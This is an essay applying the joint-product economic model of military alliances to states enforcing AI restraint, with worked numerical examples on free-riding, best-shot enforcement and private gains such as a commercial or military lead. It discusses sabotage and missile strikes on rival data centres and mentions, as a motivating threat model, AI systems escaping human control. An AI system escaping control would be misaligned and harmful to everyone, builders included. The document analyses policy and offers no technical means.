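# Private gains from stopping a rival AI project: the joint-product model of enforcing AI restraint

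## Why stopping a rival AI project invites free-riding

The joint-product model is an economic theory of why states pay for things that also benefit other states. Todd Sandler, James Murdoch and other economists developed it to explain defence spending in military alliances, where an older, simpler theory implied that small members would leave most of the spending to the largest one. In the joint-product model, one activity can have several outputs, or joint products, some of which benefit only the state that pays for it. For example, a frigate helps deter the alliance's common enemy and also guards its owner's fishing grounds.

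The model may also be relevant to a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) governance. Restraint here means a limit on developing more capable AI, whether a state accepts it for itself or imposes it on another. Enforcement is action by one state to stop or slow another's AI project, ranging from export controls to an air strike. A state that stops a dangerous project abroad protects every other state the project endangered, including those that did nothing. Enforcement is also expensive and risky, so each state that would benefit has reason to hope that another will act.

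### Why a state would stop another's project, and how

A rival AI project raises two fears. The developer could lose control of its system and harm other countries as well as its own, or it could keep control and give its government a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives both as reasons to stop a rival from building superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also discusses both, but treats loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

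An AI system that escapes control threatens everyone, including its builders, while a military advantage from AI threatens only the builders' rivals.

The mildest way to stop a rival project is to deny it hardware. Several works, including *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treat export controls on advanced chips as a form of non-proliferation. That paper also lists ways to tighten the controls, such as a registry of individually numbered chips and on-chip features for checking location. Cyber sabotage goes further, since it damages a project already under way. Physical attack on data centres is the most drastic option. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical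 disasters* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that one facility in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Iran was fighting a war, not trying to halt an AI project. The strikes are evidence that drones can put a data centre out of use for months, but not that a developer with sites elsewhere would lose much time.

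States could also agree on restraint and enforce the agreement together. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a violator and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to enforce AI restraint without a treaty, through a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals can escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If the threat is credible, nobody needs to carry it out, because no state will start a project that it expects its rivals to stop.

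*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence of this kind over a race because it slows both sides, but concedes the danger of military escalation. If projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher add that security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. That balance looks difficult to maintain for long. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state does not know when to act if it cannot tell how far a rival has got.

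Suppose these difficulties can be resolved, and several states can detect and disable a dangerous project. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, any one rival is enough to stop it. That makes the threat more credible in one way, since the builder has more than one rival to fear, but it also gives each rival a reason to wait for another to act.

### What Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO

Economists call something a pure public good if nobody can exclude others from its benefits and one user's benefit leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give three international examples: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. A satellite network doesn't qualify because its owner can refuse access, and ocean fish stocks don't qualify because a fish that one country catches is no longer available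 to the rest.

Free-riding means contributing little or nothing to a shared benefit because others will provide it. It does not require bad faith. Imagine that four states each value the end of an AI project at 40, in whatever unit, and that the state that ends it would have to give up 100. Ending the project is worthwhile for the group, which values it at 160 in total, but no single state will give up 100 for something worth 40 to it.

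Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO. They asked why the United States carried so much of the burden, and why the allies together kept providing smaller forces than they had themselves declared necessary. Some people at the time attributed this to American moral superiority and a lack of responsibility among the other allies. Olson and Zeckhauser thought ordinary national interest could explain both facts.

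In their account, each government buys defence until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit of that unit to its own country. It pays the whole cost and ignores the benefit to its allies, which is much of the total. The alliance as a whole would do better to keep buying until the cost of the last unit equalled its benefit to all the members together. Because every member stops before that point, the alliance ends up with too little defence by its own members' standards.

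The burden is lopsided because of how each government responds to its allies' defence spending. An ally's defence works like a gift of income, and a government will usually spend part of such a gift on other things by cutting its own military budget. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it if it stood alone. Once it has done so, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so in the simplest version of the model it buys none. In a more realistic version, Big Atlantis becomes less willing to buy defence as it gives up more of other goods, and Little Atlantis pays something, but less than its proportionate share.

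They checked the prediction against the 1964 budgets of 14 NATO members. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation is statistically significant but loose. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and tiny Luxembourg 1.7%, as expected. But Portugal, the second-smallest economy on the list, spent 7.7%, the second-highest share.

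Portugal is an exception. Olson and Zeckhauser mention elsewhere in the article that it was raising troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, then its colony. This had nothing to do with NATO, but it may have added to NATO's strength. They conceded that when armed forces bring such "non-collective benefits", members have an incentive to keep larger forces, which makes both underprovision and the uneven burden less severe. They even concluded that an alliance whose members distrust one another may field more troops than a harmonious one. The joint-product model grew out of their point about non-collective benefits.

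Two other qualifications in the article bear on AI. First, in all-out war or extreme insecurity, a country may not cut its own effort when an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. Governments that feared a rival's AI project as much as that might not reduce their efforts either, although the total effort could still fall short of what would be best for all of them. Second, the pattern changes when allies agree in advance to split each additional cost. NATO paid for its common depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, and the smaller economies tended to devote a larger share of their income to them than the big ones did. An enforcement coalition could in principle split its spending the same way, but it is hard to see how it would divide the risk of retaliation.

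### How well the description fits AI

The idea that AI safety is a global public good is now fairly common. Blomquist and colleagues trace it through several statements from 2024, including the final report of a United Nations advisory body and a statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appeals to the same common interest, arguing that no country benefits from AI incidents, even where countries compete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that each actor gains when others invest in safety and would prefer to let them bear the cost.

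Most of this literature is about research, standards and shared knowledge, but stopping a project abroad fits the definition of a public good at least as well. If a project that could have escaped control never finishes, Denmark is safer whether or not it helped, and nobody can take that safety away from Denmark alone. Protecting one more country takes no extra effort. But the state that acts loses chip sales or faces reprisals.

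States also face a related temptation in their own AI development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments may hesitate over safety measures that slow their domestic AI industry, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. A state can therefore free-ride by continuing to race while others hold back, or by holding back itself and leaving others to deal with the violator. Olson and Zeckhauser's argument applies most directly to the second.

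The fit is far from perfect, however, most obviously because not everyone counts the result as a benefit. The state that loses its project is unlikely to see it as one unless it comes to share the fear of losing control of AI. If the danger was that the project would give its builder a military advantage, the builder's allies may have wanted that advantage. An attack that leads to a wider war would also harm states that had no part in the decision, so enforcement can produce shared harm as well as a shared benefit.

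How individual efforts combine also matters. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that allies' efforts add up, which is roughly true of armies but may not be true of stopping an AI project. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, made early use of the economist Scott Barrett's classification, in which defence against an asteroid depends on the "single best effort" and nuclear non-proliferation on "mutual restraint". Sabotaging one project resembles asteroid defence, because a single capable state can do it alone. A lasting halt requires every capable state to hold back, as non-proliferation does. Chip controls are a third case, because chips still get through if one important supplier keeps selling.

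When one state's effort is enough to stop a project, free-riding does not prevent action if some state's own stake exceeds the cost. In the example above, a state that valued the end of the project at 120 would bear the cost of 100, and the other three would ride free. A state that knows it is the only one able to stop a project cannot wait for another to do it. Few states are candidates to act in any case. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that the United States and China are currently the main actors in AI development, and predicts that coordination will get harder if more countries join them.

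Some authors doubt that much enforcement would be necessary. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears that the other will. If leaders understood this, the paper argues, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce restraint. *The Closing Window* is less optimistic about deterrence because leaders may be reluctant to commit to military action, but it suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to follow through. That seems plausible about the strength of their motive, but it leaves open who would act, because a government can badly want a project stopped and still prefer that another government carry out the attack.

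### Two claims about private gain

Blomquist and colleagues come closest to the joint-product idea in a paragraph on what Olson called a "privileged group", actors with enough resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. They suggest that a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards mainly to serve its own interests and preserve its technological advantage, and that the rest of the world could still benefit. They also warn that such unilateral action may intensify the race. But they do not separate the enforcer's share of the common safety from what it alone gains, and the joint-product model depends on that distinction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a formal model of AI rivalry, but it covers when competitors will slow themselves down, and it finds that they keep racing when the hazard is low. A limited search of the web and arXiv, by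 the model's name and by topic, found no published work that applies the joint-product model to AI restraint.

Under the joint-product model, a state is more likely to stop a rival's AI project if doing so brings it a private gain as well as safety. A private gain is a benefit the state need not share, such as a commercial or military lead.

The other claim is that a state that profits from enforcement gives everyone else grounds to suspect it of stopping rivals to gain a monopoly on a capability, regardless of how dangerous their projects are.

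## The joint-product model step by step

Over the next two decades other economists turned Olson and Zeckhauser's point about non-collective benefits into a second theory of alliances. In 1967 Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou treated military spending as a source of several outputs. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, then classed part of defence spending as an impure public good, one that a country can partly withhold or divide. Sandler (1977), in *Impurity of Defense*, examined thinning, the loss of protection on each stretch of border when the same army has to guard a longer one. Thinning gives an alliance a reason to limit its membership that does not exist for a pure public good.

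Murdoch and Sandler applied the idea in 1982 and 1984 to changes in NATO members' budgets that the older theory could not explain. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, developed a general mathematical version that covers any purchase benefiting both the buyer and other people. They suggested applying it to charity and national saving as well as to armies. When Murdoch surveyed the field for a handbook in *Military alliances* (1995), the joint-product model was already a standard approach alongside the pure public-good model.

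A nuclear deterrent protects 18 allies about as well as it protects 15, provided the enemy believes the threat. By contrast, British troops in the Falklands served Britain alone, and Greek and Turkish forces in Cyprus served mainly Greece and Turkey (Sandler and Murdoch 2000, *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*). Most conventional forces, like the frigate that also guards fishing grounds, produce both shared and private benefits.

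### The state's choice

Suppose a state divides its income between an activity, q, which costs p per unit, and everything else, y, which costs 1 per unit. Each unit of q yields α units of a private output, x, and β units of a shared output, Z. The state gets x only from its own q. It gets Z from its own q and also from everyone else's, and the part that comes from the others is its spill-in. (Cornes and Sandler write β for the private yield and γ for the shared one, so their equations look different.)

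The state's marginal rate of substitution for x, or MRS(x), is the amount of y it would give up for one more unit of x. MRS(Z) is the same thing for Z. One more unit of q therefore brings private output worth α·MRS(x) and shared output worth β·MRS(Z). The state keeps buying until the two together are worth just what the unit costs:

α·MRS(x) + β·MRS(Z) = p

The model assumes that each state takes the others' contributions as given and does not try to influence them. Cornes and Sandler concede that this assumption is hard to defend literally for two parties, who would surely notice each other's reactions, and is easier to accept for large groups.

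The group as a whole would want each state to count what its shared output is worth to everybody. With n states, the efficient condition is:

α·MRS(x) + β·[MRS₁(Z) + MRS₂(Z) + … + MRSₙ(Z)] = p

Only the second term has changed. Nobody else receives x, so there is nothing to add up in the first.

If α = 0, the activity has no private output and the model reduces to Olson and Zeckhauser's. If β = 0, the activity is an ordinary private purchase like food, so the two conditions are identical and a self-interested state buys the efficient amount.

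Between these extremes, the state ignores a benefit equal to β times the value of Z to all the others. This expression does not contain α, so a state with a large private gain from acting still ignores the benefit to its neighbours, just as a state with no private gain does. But the private gain leads it to choose more q, which increases Z, and a further unit of Z is then usually worth less to the neighbours. The neglected benefit therefore shrinks, but it disappears only if the others have so much Z that they would give up nothing for more. Cornes and Sandler allow for that case, in which self-interested behaviour can be efficient, but otherwise Z is still under-provided.

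### An illustration with identical states

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Each of n identical states has the utility function

y + a·ln(q) + b·ln(Q)

where Q is the sum of all the states' q, the price of q is 1, and α and β are both 1. The number a measures how much a state cares about its private output, and b how much it cares about the shared one. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before.

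An extra unit is worth a/q to the state as private output and b/Q as shared output, so the state stops contributing where a/q + b/Q = 1. Because the states are identical, Q = nq, and each contributes a + b/n. But the shared output from an extra unit is worth b/Q to each of the n states, so the condition for the efficient amount is a/q + nb/Q = 1, and each state should contribute a + b.

With b fixed at 10, the results for two and ten states are:

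| Number of states | Private value, a | Each state contributes | Efficient contribution | Ratio | Loss per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 0.55 | 3.0 |

The last column gives the income that would be worth as much to each state as moving to the efficient contribution.

When a rises from 0 to 10, private gain raises the ratio of actual to efficient provision from 0.50 to 0.75 with two states, and from 0.10 to 0.55 with ten. The absolute gap does not change, because actual and efficient provision rise by the same amount. Each of the two states still falls 5 units short, and each of the ten still falls 9 units short. The loss shrinks because missing 5 units harms a state less when it benefits from a total of 30 than when it benefits from a total of 10.

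The ratio in the table is the index of easy riding that Cornes and Sandler proposed. They preferred "easy" to "free" because a free rider, strictly speaking, contributes nothing, while most states in such situations contribute something but less than they should. They also warned against reading the index as a measure of welfare, and the table shows why. Ten states with a private gain score slightly better on the index than two states without one (0.55 against 0.50), yet each of the ten loses more.

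Private gain also changes how a state responds when others do more. A state's reaction path is the curve showing how much it contributes for each amount the others contribute. With two states and a = 0, the path falls one for one, so if the other state adds a unit, this one cuts a unit and the total stays the same. With a = 10, it cuts only 0.2 of a unit, measured at the point where both contribute 15. The cut is smaller because the other state's effort replaces the shared output but not the private output, some of which a state would lose by cutting back. With a = 10, this state would never contribute less than 10, however much the other did.

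When a = 0, the model does not determine how much each state contributes. The condition b/Q = 1 fixes the total at 10, which the states could reach by contributing 5 each or by one contributing 10 and the other nothing. Each state therefore has an incentive to hold out and let the other contribute. If both states have even a small private gain, equal contributions are the only stable outcome in the example.

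This result depends on both states having the same private gain. Suppose only one of the two has a private value of 10, and both still have b = 10. The state with the private gain contributes 20. An extra unit would then be worth only 0.5 to the other state, so it free rides completely and contributes nothing. The total of 20 is twice what the states would provide if neither had a private gain, but it is still below the efficient total of 30.

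### The excludable share

In *The Political Economy of NATO* (1999), Sandler and Hartley summarise the balance between the outputs as the excludable share, which is the benefits a state can withhold from others divided by the total benefits of the activity. The share is near 0 for a nuclear deterrent and near 1 for an army used to put down unrest at home.

In the example with identical states, the excludable share of the last efficient unit is a/(a + b), which is 0.5 when a and b are both 10. If s stands for this share, the index of easy riding works out as:

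s + (1 − s)/n

As the number of states grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the index falls towards s. Provision therefore never drops below half the efficient level when the share is a half, however large the group, but it falls towards zero when the share is zero. The formula comes from the logarithms in this example and would not hold for every utility function, but it gives a fair idea of why the share matters more in large groups than in small ones.

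Sandler and Hartley use the ratio to make several predictions. As the excludable share rises, a country's contribution should depend more on what it gets from its own spending and less on the size of its economy, so rich members should carry less of the burden for poor ones. Total provision should come closer to the efficient level. The alliance should also have less need for a central authority that can tell members what to spend. If countries can withhold deployments, the alliance can act like a club and charge members for protection.

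The share can also change over time. Sandler and Hartley expect precision-guided munitions to raise it, because these munitions make conventional weapons more effective and more important. Sandler and Murdoch think that NATO's strategy of striking deep behind enemy lines, adopted in 1984, tended to lower it, because thinning and the exact position of troops along the front mattered less. Both pairs infer these changes from doctrine and equipment, since no government publishes its excludable share. An analyst therefore has some freedom to decide after the event which way the share must have moved.

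A ratio of total benefits can also mislead because the state's decision depends on what the next unit adds. A country's first frigate may do a lot to protect its fishing grounds, while its tenth adds almost nothing. The navy could then have a high excludable share overall even though the country has no private reason to buy an eleventh ship. The share reliably predicts behaviour only if the private output keeps growing as the state does more.

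When contributors also receive private output, the distribution of income among them can affect total provision. The economist Peter Warr showed in 1981 that in the pure public model, moving income from one contributing state to another leaves the total unchanged, because the state that loses income cuts its contribution by as much as the other raises its own. Cornes and Sandler point out that this result fails once each contributor also gets a private benefit. A transfer to a state with a stronger private motive can then increase the total.

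### When one state's effort encourages another's

In the example above, a state always does a little less when others do more. Cornes and Sandler show that a state can instead do more when others do more, in which case its reaction path slopes upward.

It requires the private output, x, and the shared output, Z, to be complements. They are complements if a state would pay more for a unit of x after receiving more Z and losing just enough income to leave it as well off as before.

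An extra unit of Z from abroad makes further Z less valuable to the state, which already has more of it, and makes x more valuable. Suppose, again for illustration, that the value of a further unit of Z falls by 0.2 and that of a further unit of x rises by 0.3. If each unit of the state's own q yields one unit of both, q is now worth 0.1 more to the state, which increases q. If each unit of q still yields one unit of Z but only half a unit of x, the private gain is 0.15 and the shared loss is still 0.2, so the state reduces q. Complementarity therefore leads the state to increase q only if each unit yields enough x for the private gain to exceed the shared loss.

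Spill-ins can also raise a state's contribution through an income effect. A state that gets free protection is in effect richer, and it may spend part of what it saves on more q. This can happen without complementarity if the state's demand for one of the outputs rises strongly with income.

NATO's change of doctrine in the 1960s is the standard example of complements. In its first decades the alliance relied on the American threat of nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack, and a European member could add little to that. Under the doctrine of flexible response, NATO would meet an attack with a proportionate reply, and the early fighting would probably involve conventional forces on European soil. Nuclear and conventional forces now had to work together. A country that neglected its army while its neighbours built up theirs risked becoming the weak point where the enemy would attack.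 Murdoch and Sandler therefore predicted in 1984 that members would cut their budgets less in response to their allies' spending, or even raise them, and reported strong support for this in nine members' budgets. Sandler and Hartley date the doctrine to 1967 and Cornes and Sandler date it to 1973, which could matter when looking for a break in the spending data.

When paths slope upward, each newcomer's contribution encourages existing members to do more, so the index of easy riding can rise as the group grows, contrary to the common view that larger groups do worse. Cornes and Sandler draw a case in which the index rises as the group grows from two members to four. They call their conclusion on group size agnostic because joint products make the problem worse in other cases.

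If the encouragement is too strong, though, contributions never settle. Two identical states that each answered an extra unit from the other with more than one unit of their own would keep raising their contributions. If each instead cuts its contribution by more than one unit for every unit the other adds, the two will not settle at equal contributions. One will end up contributing most of the total, and which one it is depends only on where each started.

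### When contributing pays whatever the others do

So far each state has chosen how much to contribute. Sometimes the choice is closer to yes or no, and a large enough private gain can then determine whether a state contributes. Sandler and Sargent (1995), in *Management of Transnational Commons*, include the pattern of payoffs among the factors that determine whether countries coordinate on a treaty. Sandler and Hartley show how private gain changes that pattern, using an example of two allies who each decide whether to provide one unit of defence.

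A unit costs its provider 6 and gives each ally a benefit of 4. If both allies provide one, each gets 8 in benefits at a cost of 6, a net gain of 2. If only one provides a unit, it loses 2 and the other gains 4. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and both get nothing. This is the Prisoners' Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each have reason not to.

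The next step adds a private gain of 1 for whoever provides a unit. If both allies contribute, each now gets 3. An ally that leaves the contribution to the other still gets 4, so the dilemma remains. But the temptation to back out of a joint effort is weaker, because doing so now gains an ally 1 instead of 2.

In Sandler and Hartley's last case, the private gain is 7 for ally A and 2 for ally B. If both contribute, A gets 9. If only A contributes, it gets 4 + 7 − 6 = 5. (The book prints 1 here, but its own figures give 5.) If only B contributes, A gets 4, and if neither does, A gets nothing. A does better by contributing whatever B does, so contributing is its dominant strategy. B is indifferent, because its private gain of 2 equals the difference between the cost of 6 and its benefit of 4. Sandler and Hartley suggest that A would be wise to give B part of its winnings to persuade it to contribute.

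Contributing is a state's dominant strategy when its private gain plus its own share of the common benefit exceeds the cost, which in this game means a private gain of more than 2. If both allies have private gains above 2, both contribute and the outcome is efficient. The claim that private gain never quite removes under-provision fails here only because the game gives each ally just one unit to provide. If each could provide a second unit with a smaller private gain, each might again stop too soon.

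The rule also assumes that contributions add up, which may not be true when the task is to stop a single AI project.

Sandler and Hartley conclude that countries most readily agree to cooperate when each gains privately from doing its part, but in those cases they would have done much of it without a treaty. A treaty that bound everyone to contribute would achieve the most where no country gains privately, but Sandler and Hartley think a treaty is least likely to form there.

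## What a state gains by halting a rival AI project

Applying the model to AI requires sorting the gains and losses from enforcement into those that other states share and those that only the enforcing state experiences.

### The gains and who receives them

Halting a rival AI project lowers the risk that an AI system escapes human control, which benefits every state, including the one whose project was halted. The size of this benefit depends on which projects remain. Suppose two projects each have an independent 10% chance of ending in a disastrous loss of control. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. Halting one project reduces that chance to 10%, and if the enforcing state runs the other, all the remaining risk comes from its own project.

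Fewer countries share the military benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage that advanced AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome their nuclear deterrents too. A state that prevents a rival from gaining either advantage also protects its allies, but a neutral country may not care much which great power is dominant. Within the enforcer's alliance, members share this benefit as they share NATO's nuclear deterrent, and they have the same incentive to free-ride.

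The remaining gains are private. The enforcing state's companies can win customers who would have bought from the rival, and its armed forces gain or keep a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of the work of skilled employees, so a country with better AI and more chips could outcompete others throughout the economy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar forecast on the ChinaTalk podcast soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all at Nobel Prize level in every field, and expected it to help with intelligence analysis and drone swarms as well as science.

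A leading state may also be able to set rules that others must follow, such as technical standards or conditions of access. In 2016, AI Impacts described an extreme version in which leaders give a superintelligent system values that favour their own country or their political allies.

Only a state with a strong AI industry can expect much from these private gains. If Denmark disabled a dangerous project, it would be safer but no closer to leading in AI. The joint-product model therefore implies that the states with the most to gain from enforcing restraint are building advanced AI themselves. Much of the commercial gain goes to companies, so it affects a government's decision only through taxes, jobs and lobbying.

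In the joint-product model, a state gets the private gain only from its own effort. But if a third country sabotaged China's leading AI project, the American lead would grow as much as if the United States had done it. The prospect of a larger lead therefore gives the United States a greater stake in the result, but no reason to do the work itself. Other gains do require a state to act, such as technical secrets it copies during a cyber operation, or control over when and on what terms the project may resume. This distinction matters a great deal if several states might act, but makes no difference if only one would.

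### What the enforcing state loses

Some losses from enforcement are also private. The project's owner can retaliate by sabotaging the enforcer's data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that ends with threats to assets unrelated to AI. The enforcer is the obvious target, while states that did not take part are probably safer.

Secrecy reduces that risk. The results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so the owner may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. But a state that keeps its attack secret can't easily ask the countries it protected to help pay for it.

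Export controls cost chipmakers sales. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a million advanced chips would be worth tens of billions of dollars, approaching 100 billion. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues that the loss grows over time because Chinese customers who cannot buy its chips turn to Huawei and help that competitor develop. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period in AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

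If he is right about the timing, a state that restricts exports may lose a market in the 2030s but have its lead when it matters most. If AI develops more slowly, the state could end up with neither the market nor the lead. Both parties to this argument have a stake in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

### Why one effort can be enough

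Halting a single project usually takes one successful effort rather than many combined contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used the term "best-shot" for public goods whose supply depends on the largest single contribution, and "weakest-link" for those whose supply depends on the smallest.

The best-shot rule suits a halted project because two weak attempts do not add up to a successful one, and a second attack on a data centre that no longer works achieves nothing. The rule is less suitable when the aim is only to slow a project down, since several cyberattacks that each delay the developer by a month may together delay it by half a year. Chip controls are closer to the weakest-link rule, because they depend on the least cooperative supplier.

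Hirshleifer found that under-provision tends to be worse under the best-shot rule than when contributions add up. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reported laboratory results that agreed. Scott Barrett, whose classification AI Impacts borrowed, however, expected states to provide best-shot goods fairly often, because at least one country is likely to be able and willing to do so alone. Both can be right, because the case for acting alone varies. For a large country in the path of an asteroid, deflecting it would be worth almost any sacrifice, but a state that must risk a war to stop an AI project of uncertain danger may well decide that its own share of the benefit is too small.

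The state that acts may not be the one that can do so at the lowest cost. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that under the best-shot rule, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes an effort. If another party could have done the job for less, Varian says the "wrong" one has done it. In his model, the rule for summed effort gives the same result because each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, so his results do not show the difference Hirshleifer found between the two rules.

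Varian also considers a case in which one party tries to make a system fail while another tries to keep it running. If the defender's cost, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker persists and the defender has to defend as hard as it can. In the case of AI, a private gain could persuade a state to continue an attack it would otherwise have abandoned. But the project's owner would then defend the project as hard as it could, which would make the attack more expensive.

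Several states may each find it worthwhile to act alone. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, study jobs that one person has to do for a whole group. Everyone would rather do the job than see it left undone, but would prefer that somebody else did it, so everyone has a reason to wait. If there is a date after which the job is no longer worth doing, the person with the highest benefit relative to cost does it at once, other things being equal, because everyone can work out that nobody else will.

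A rival project nearing completion could create such a deadline. However, the solution requires everyone to know everyone else's costs and benefits, and governments hide their capacity for sabotage. Bilodeau and Slivinski mention an earlier model by Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff in which costs are secret and people do wait, longer if their costs are higher. Such a delay would be dangerous if states were unsure how close the project was to success.

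Bilodeau and Slivinski set aside jobs with attractive perks because volunteers for them are easy to find. For example, a university department may offer its chair more pay and a larger office. The private gain a state gets from halting a rival AI project is a perk of this kind.

### A worked example

In an invented example, halting project R would cost the state that does it 100, including expected retaliation and lost exports. The reduced danger from AI would be worth 60 to state A, 30 to state B and 20 to state C. The total benefit of 110 exceeds the cost, but no state acts alone because even A would bear a cost of 100 for a benefit of 60.

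Now suppose halting R also gives state A a lead worth 50. A's benefits rise to 110, so it halts R. Its lead harms B by 15 and C by 25, through lost sales and weaker bargaining positions.

| State | Shared benefit | Effect of A's lead | Cost paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +50 | 100 | +10 |
| B | 30 | −15 | 0 | +15 |
| C | 20 | −25 | 0 | −5 |

R's owner ends at −15, after setting its share of the extra safety against the loss of its project.

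A's private gain leads it to halt the project, but B and C still free-ride completely, and B does better than A. When economists say that joint products weaken free-riding, they may mean only that someone provides more of the shared benefit. Sandler and Hartley predicted that private benefits would reduce the burden on rich allies, but they assumed that the other allies also gained from their own spending, and in this example only A does.

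The three states could instead have agreed to halt R without giving A a lead, and shared the cost in proportion to their benefits. A would have paid about 55, B 27 and C 18, and each would have gained slightly more than it paid. But B and C would each have been tempted to refuse and let the others pay. When A gains a lead by halting R, no agreement is needed, but the lead comes at C's expense.

Because one state has to cover the whole cost, the lead makes no difference until it is large enough. A halts the project only if its private gain exceeds 40, so a gain of 39 has the same effect as none. If the same gain of 50 were divided among the three states, with 20 going to A and 15 each to B and C, no state would act, because A's total benefit from acting would be only 80 and the others' would be lower. By contrast, in the earlier example where contributions were summed, every state with a private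 gain contributed something.

Even if B could halt R for 70, perhaps because it has better access to the project's suppliers, it would not do so for its own benefit of 30. A would instead halt R itself for 100. If A's lead grows no matter who halts R, both would be better off if A paid B between 70 and 100 to do it. B might still refuse, because R's owner would then retaliate against B.

Private gain can also cause too much enforcement. In the example, the four results add up to a gain of 5 for the world. If R's owner lost 25 instead of 15, the world would lose 5, but A would still gain 10 and so would still act.

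Economists have found something similar among firms. Keeping a newcomer out of a market helps every established firm, including those that leave the effort to others. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that established firms still do not do too little to keep newcomers out, and may keep one out even when they would all earn more by letting it in. Kovenock and Roy (2005), in *Free Riding in Noncooperative Entry Deterrence with Differentiated Products*, showed that firms can do too little if their products differ enough, although they still tend to do too much when the differences are moderate. The parallel with states is loose, since firms in these models do not risk a war.

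A private gain that harms others might start a race to enforce. Suppose C could also halt R for 100, and would get a lead worth 85 if it acted first. C would then end at +5, compared with −5 if it left the job to A, so it would want to act before A did. Bilodeau and Slivinski mention a professor who becomes head of department only to keep someone else out, and note that their waiting game does not apply to such a case. Several states hurrying to attack the same project could be more dangerous than several states waiting, because each would have less time to check that the project was really a threat.

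### How third states reduce the value of a lead

A state's lead is its margin over its nearest rival, so the gain from halting that rival's project is limited by how close the next rival is. Suppose R's owner is six months behind A in AI, and another state is two years behind. Halting R increases A's lead from six months to two years. If the other state is only eight months behind, A's lead increases by two months, although the operation costs as much and removes the same danger.

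Research on contests describes the same problem. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) explains that sabotaging a rival improves the chances of all the remaining contestants, while working harder improves only one's own. The saboteur's share of the benefit therefore shrinks as the number of contestants grows. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon for this reason. Private gain should be a stronger motive, then, when two states are far ahead of the rest than when five are close together.

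A lead can also shrink after the project has stopped. If A's lead in the example is worth 10 a year and lasts five years, A gets 50. But if another state catches up after three years, A gets only 30, and its total benefit of 90 no longer covers the cost. A would therefore act only if it expected its lead to last more than four years. That is a lot to expect in a field that changes as quickly as AI, unless most of the gain comes early.

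Halting R may make A the obvious target for sabotage. In several of the models that Amegashie surveys, the strongest contestant attracts the most sabotage because it is the greatest threat to the others. Hendrycks and colleagues expect much the same of the great powers, which they think will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. A should therefore expect to lose some of the lead it would gain by halting R.

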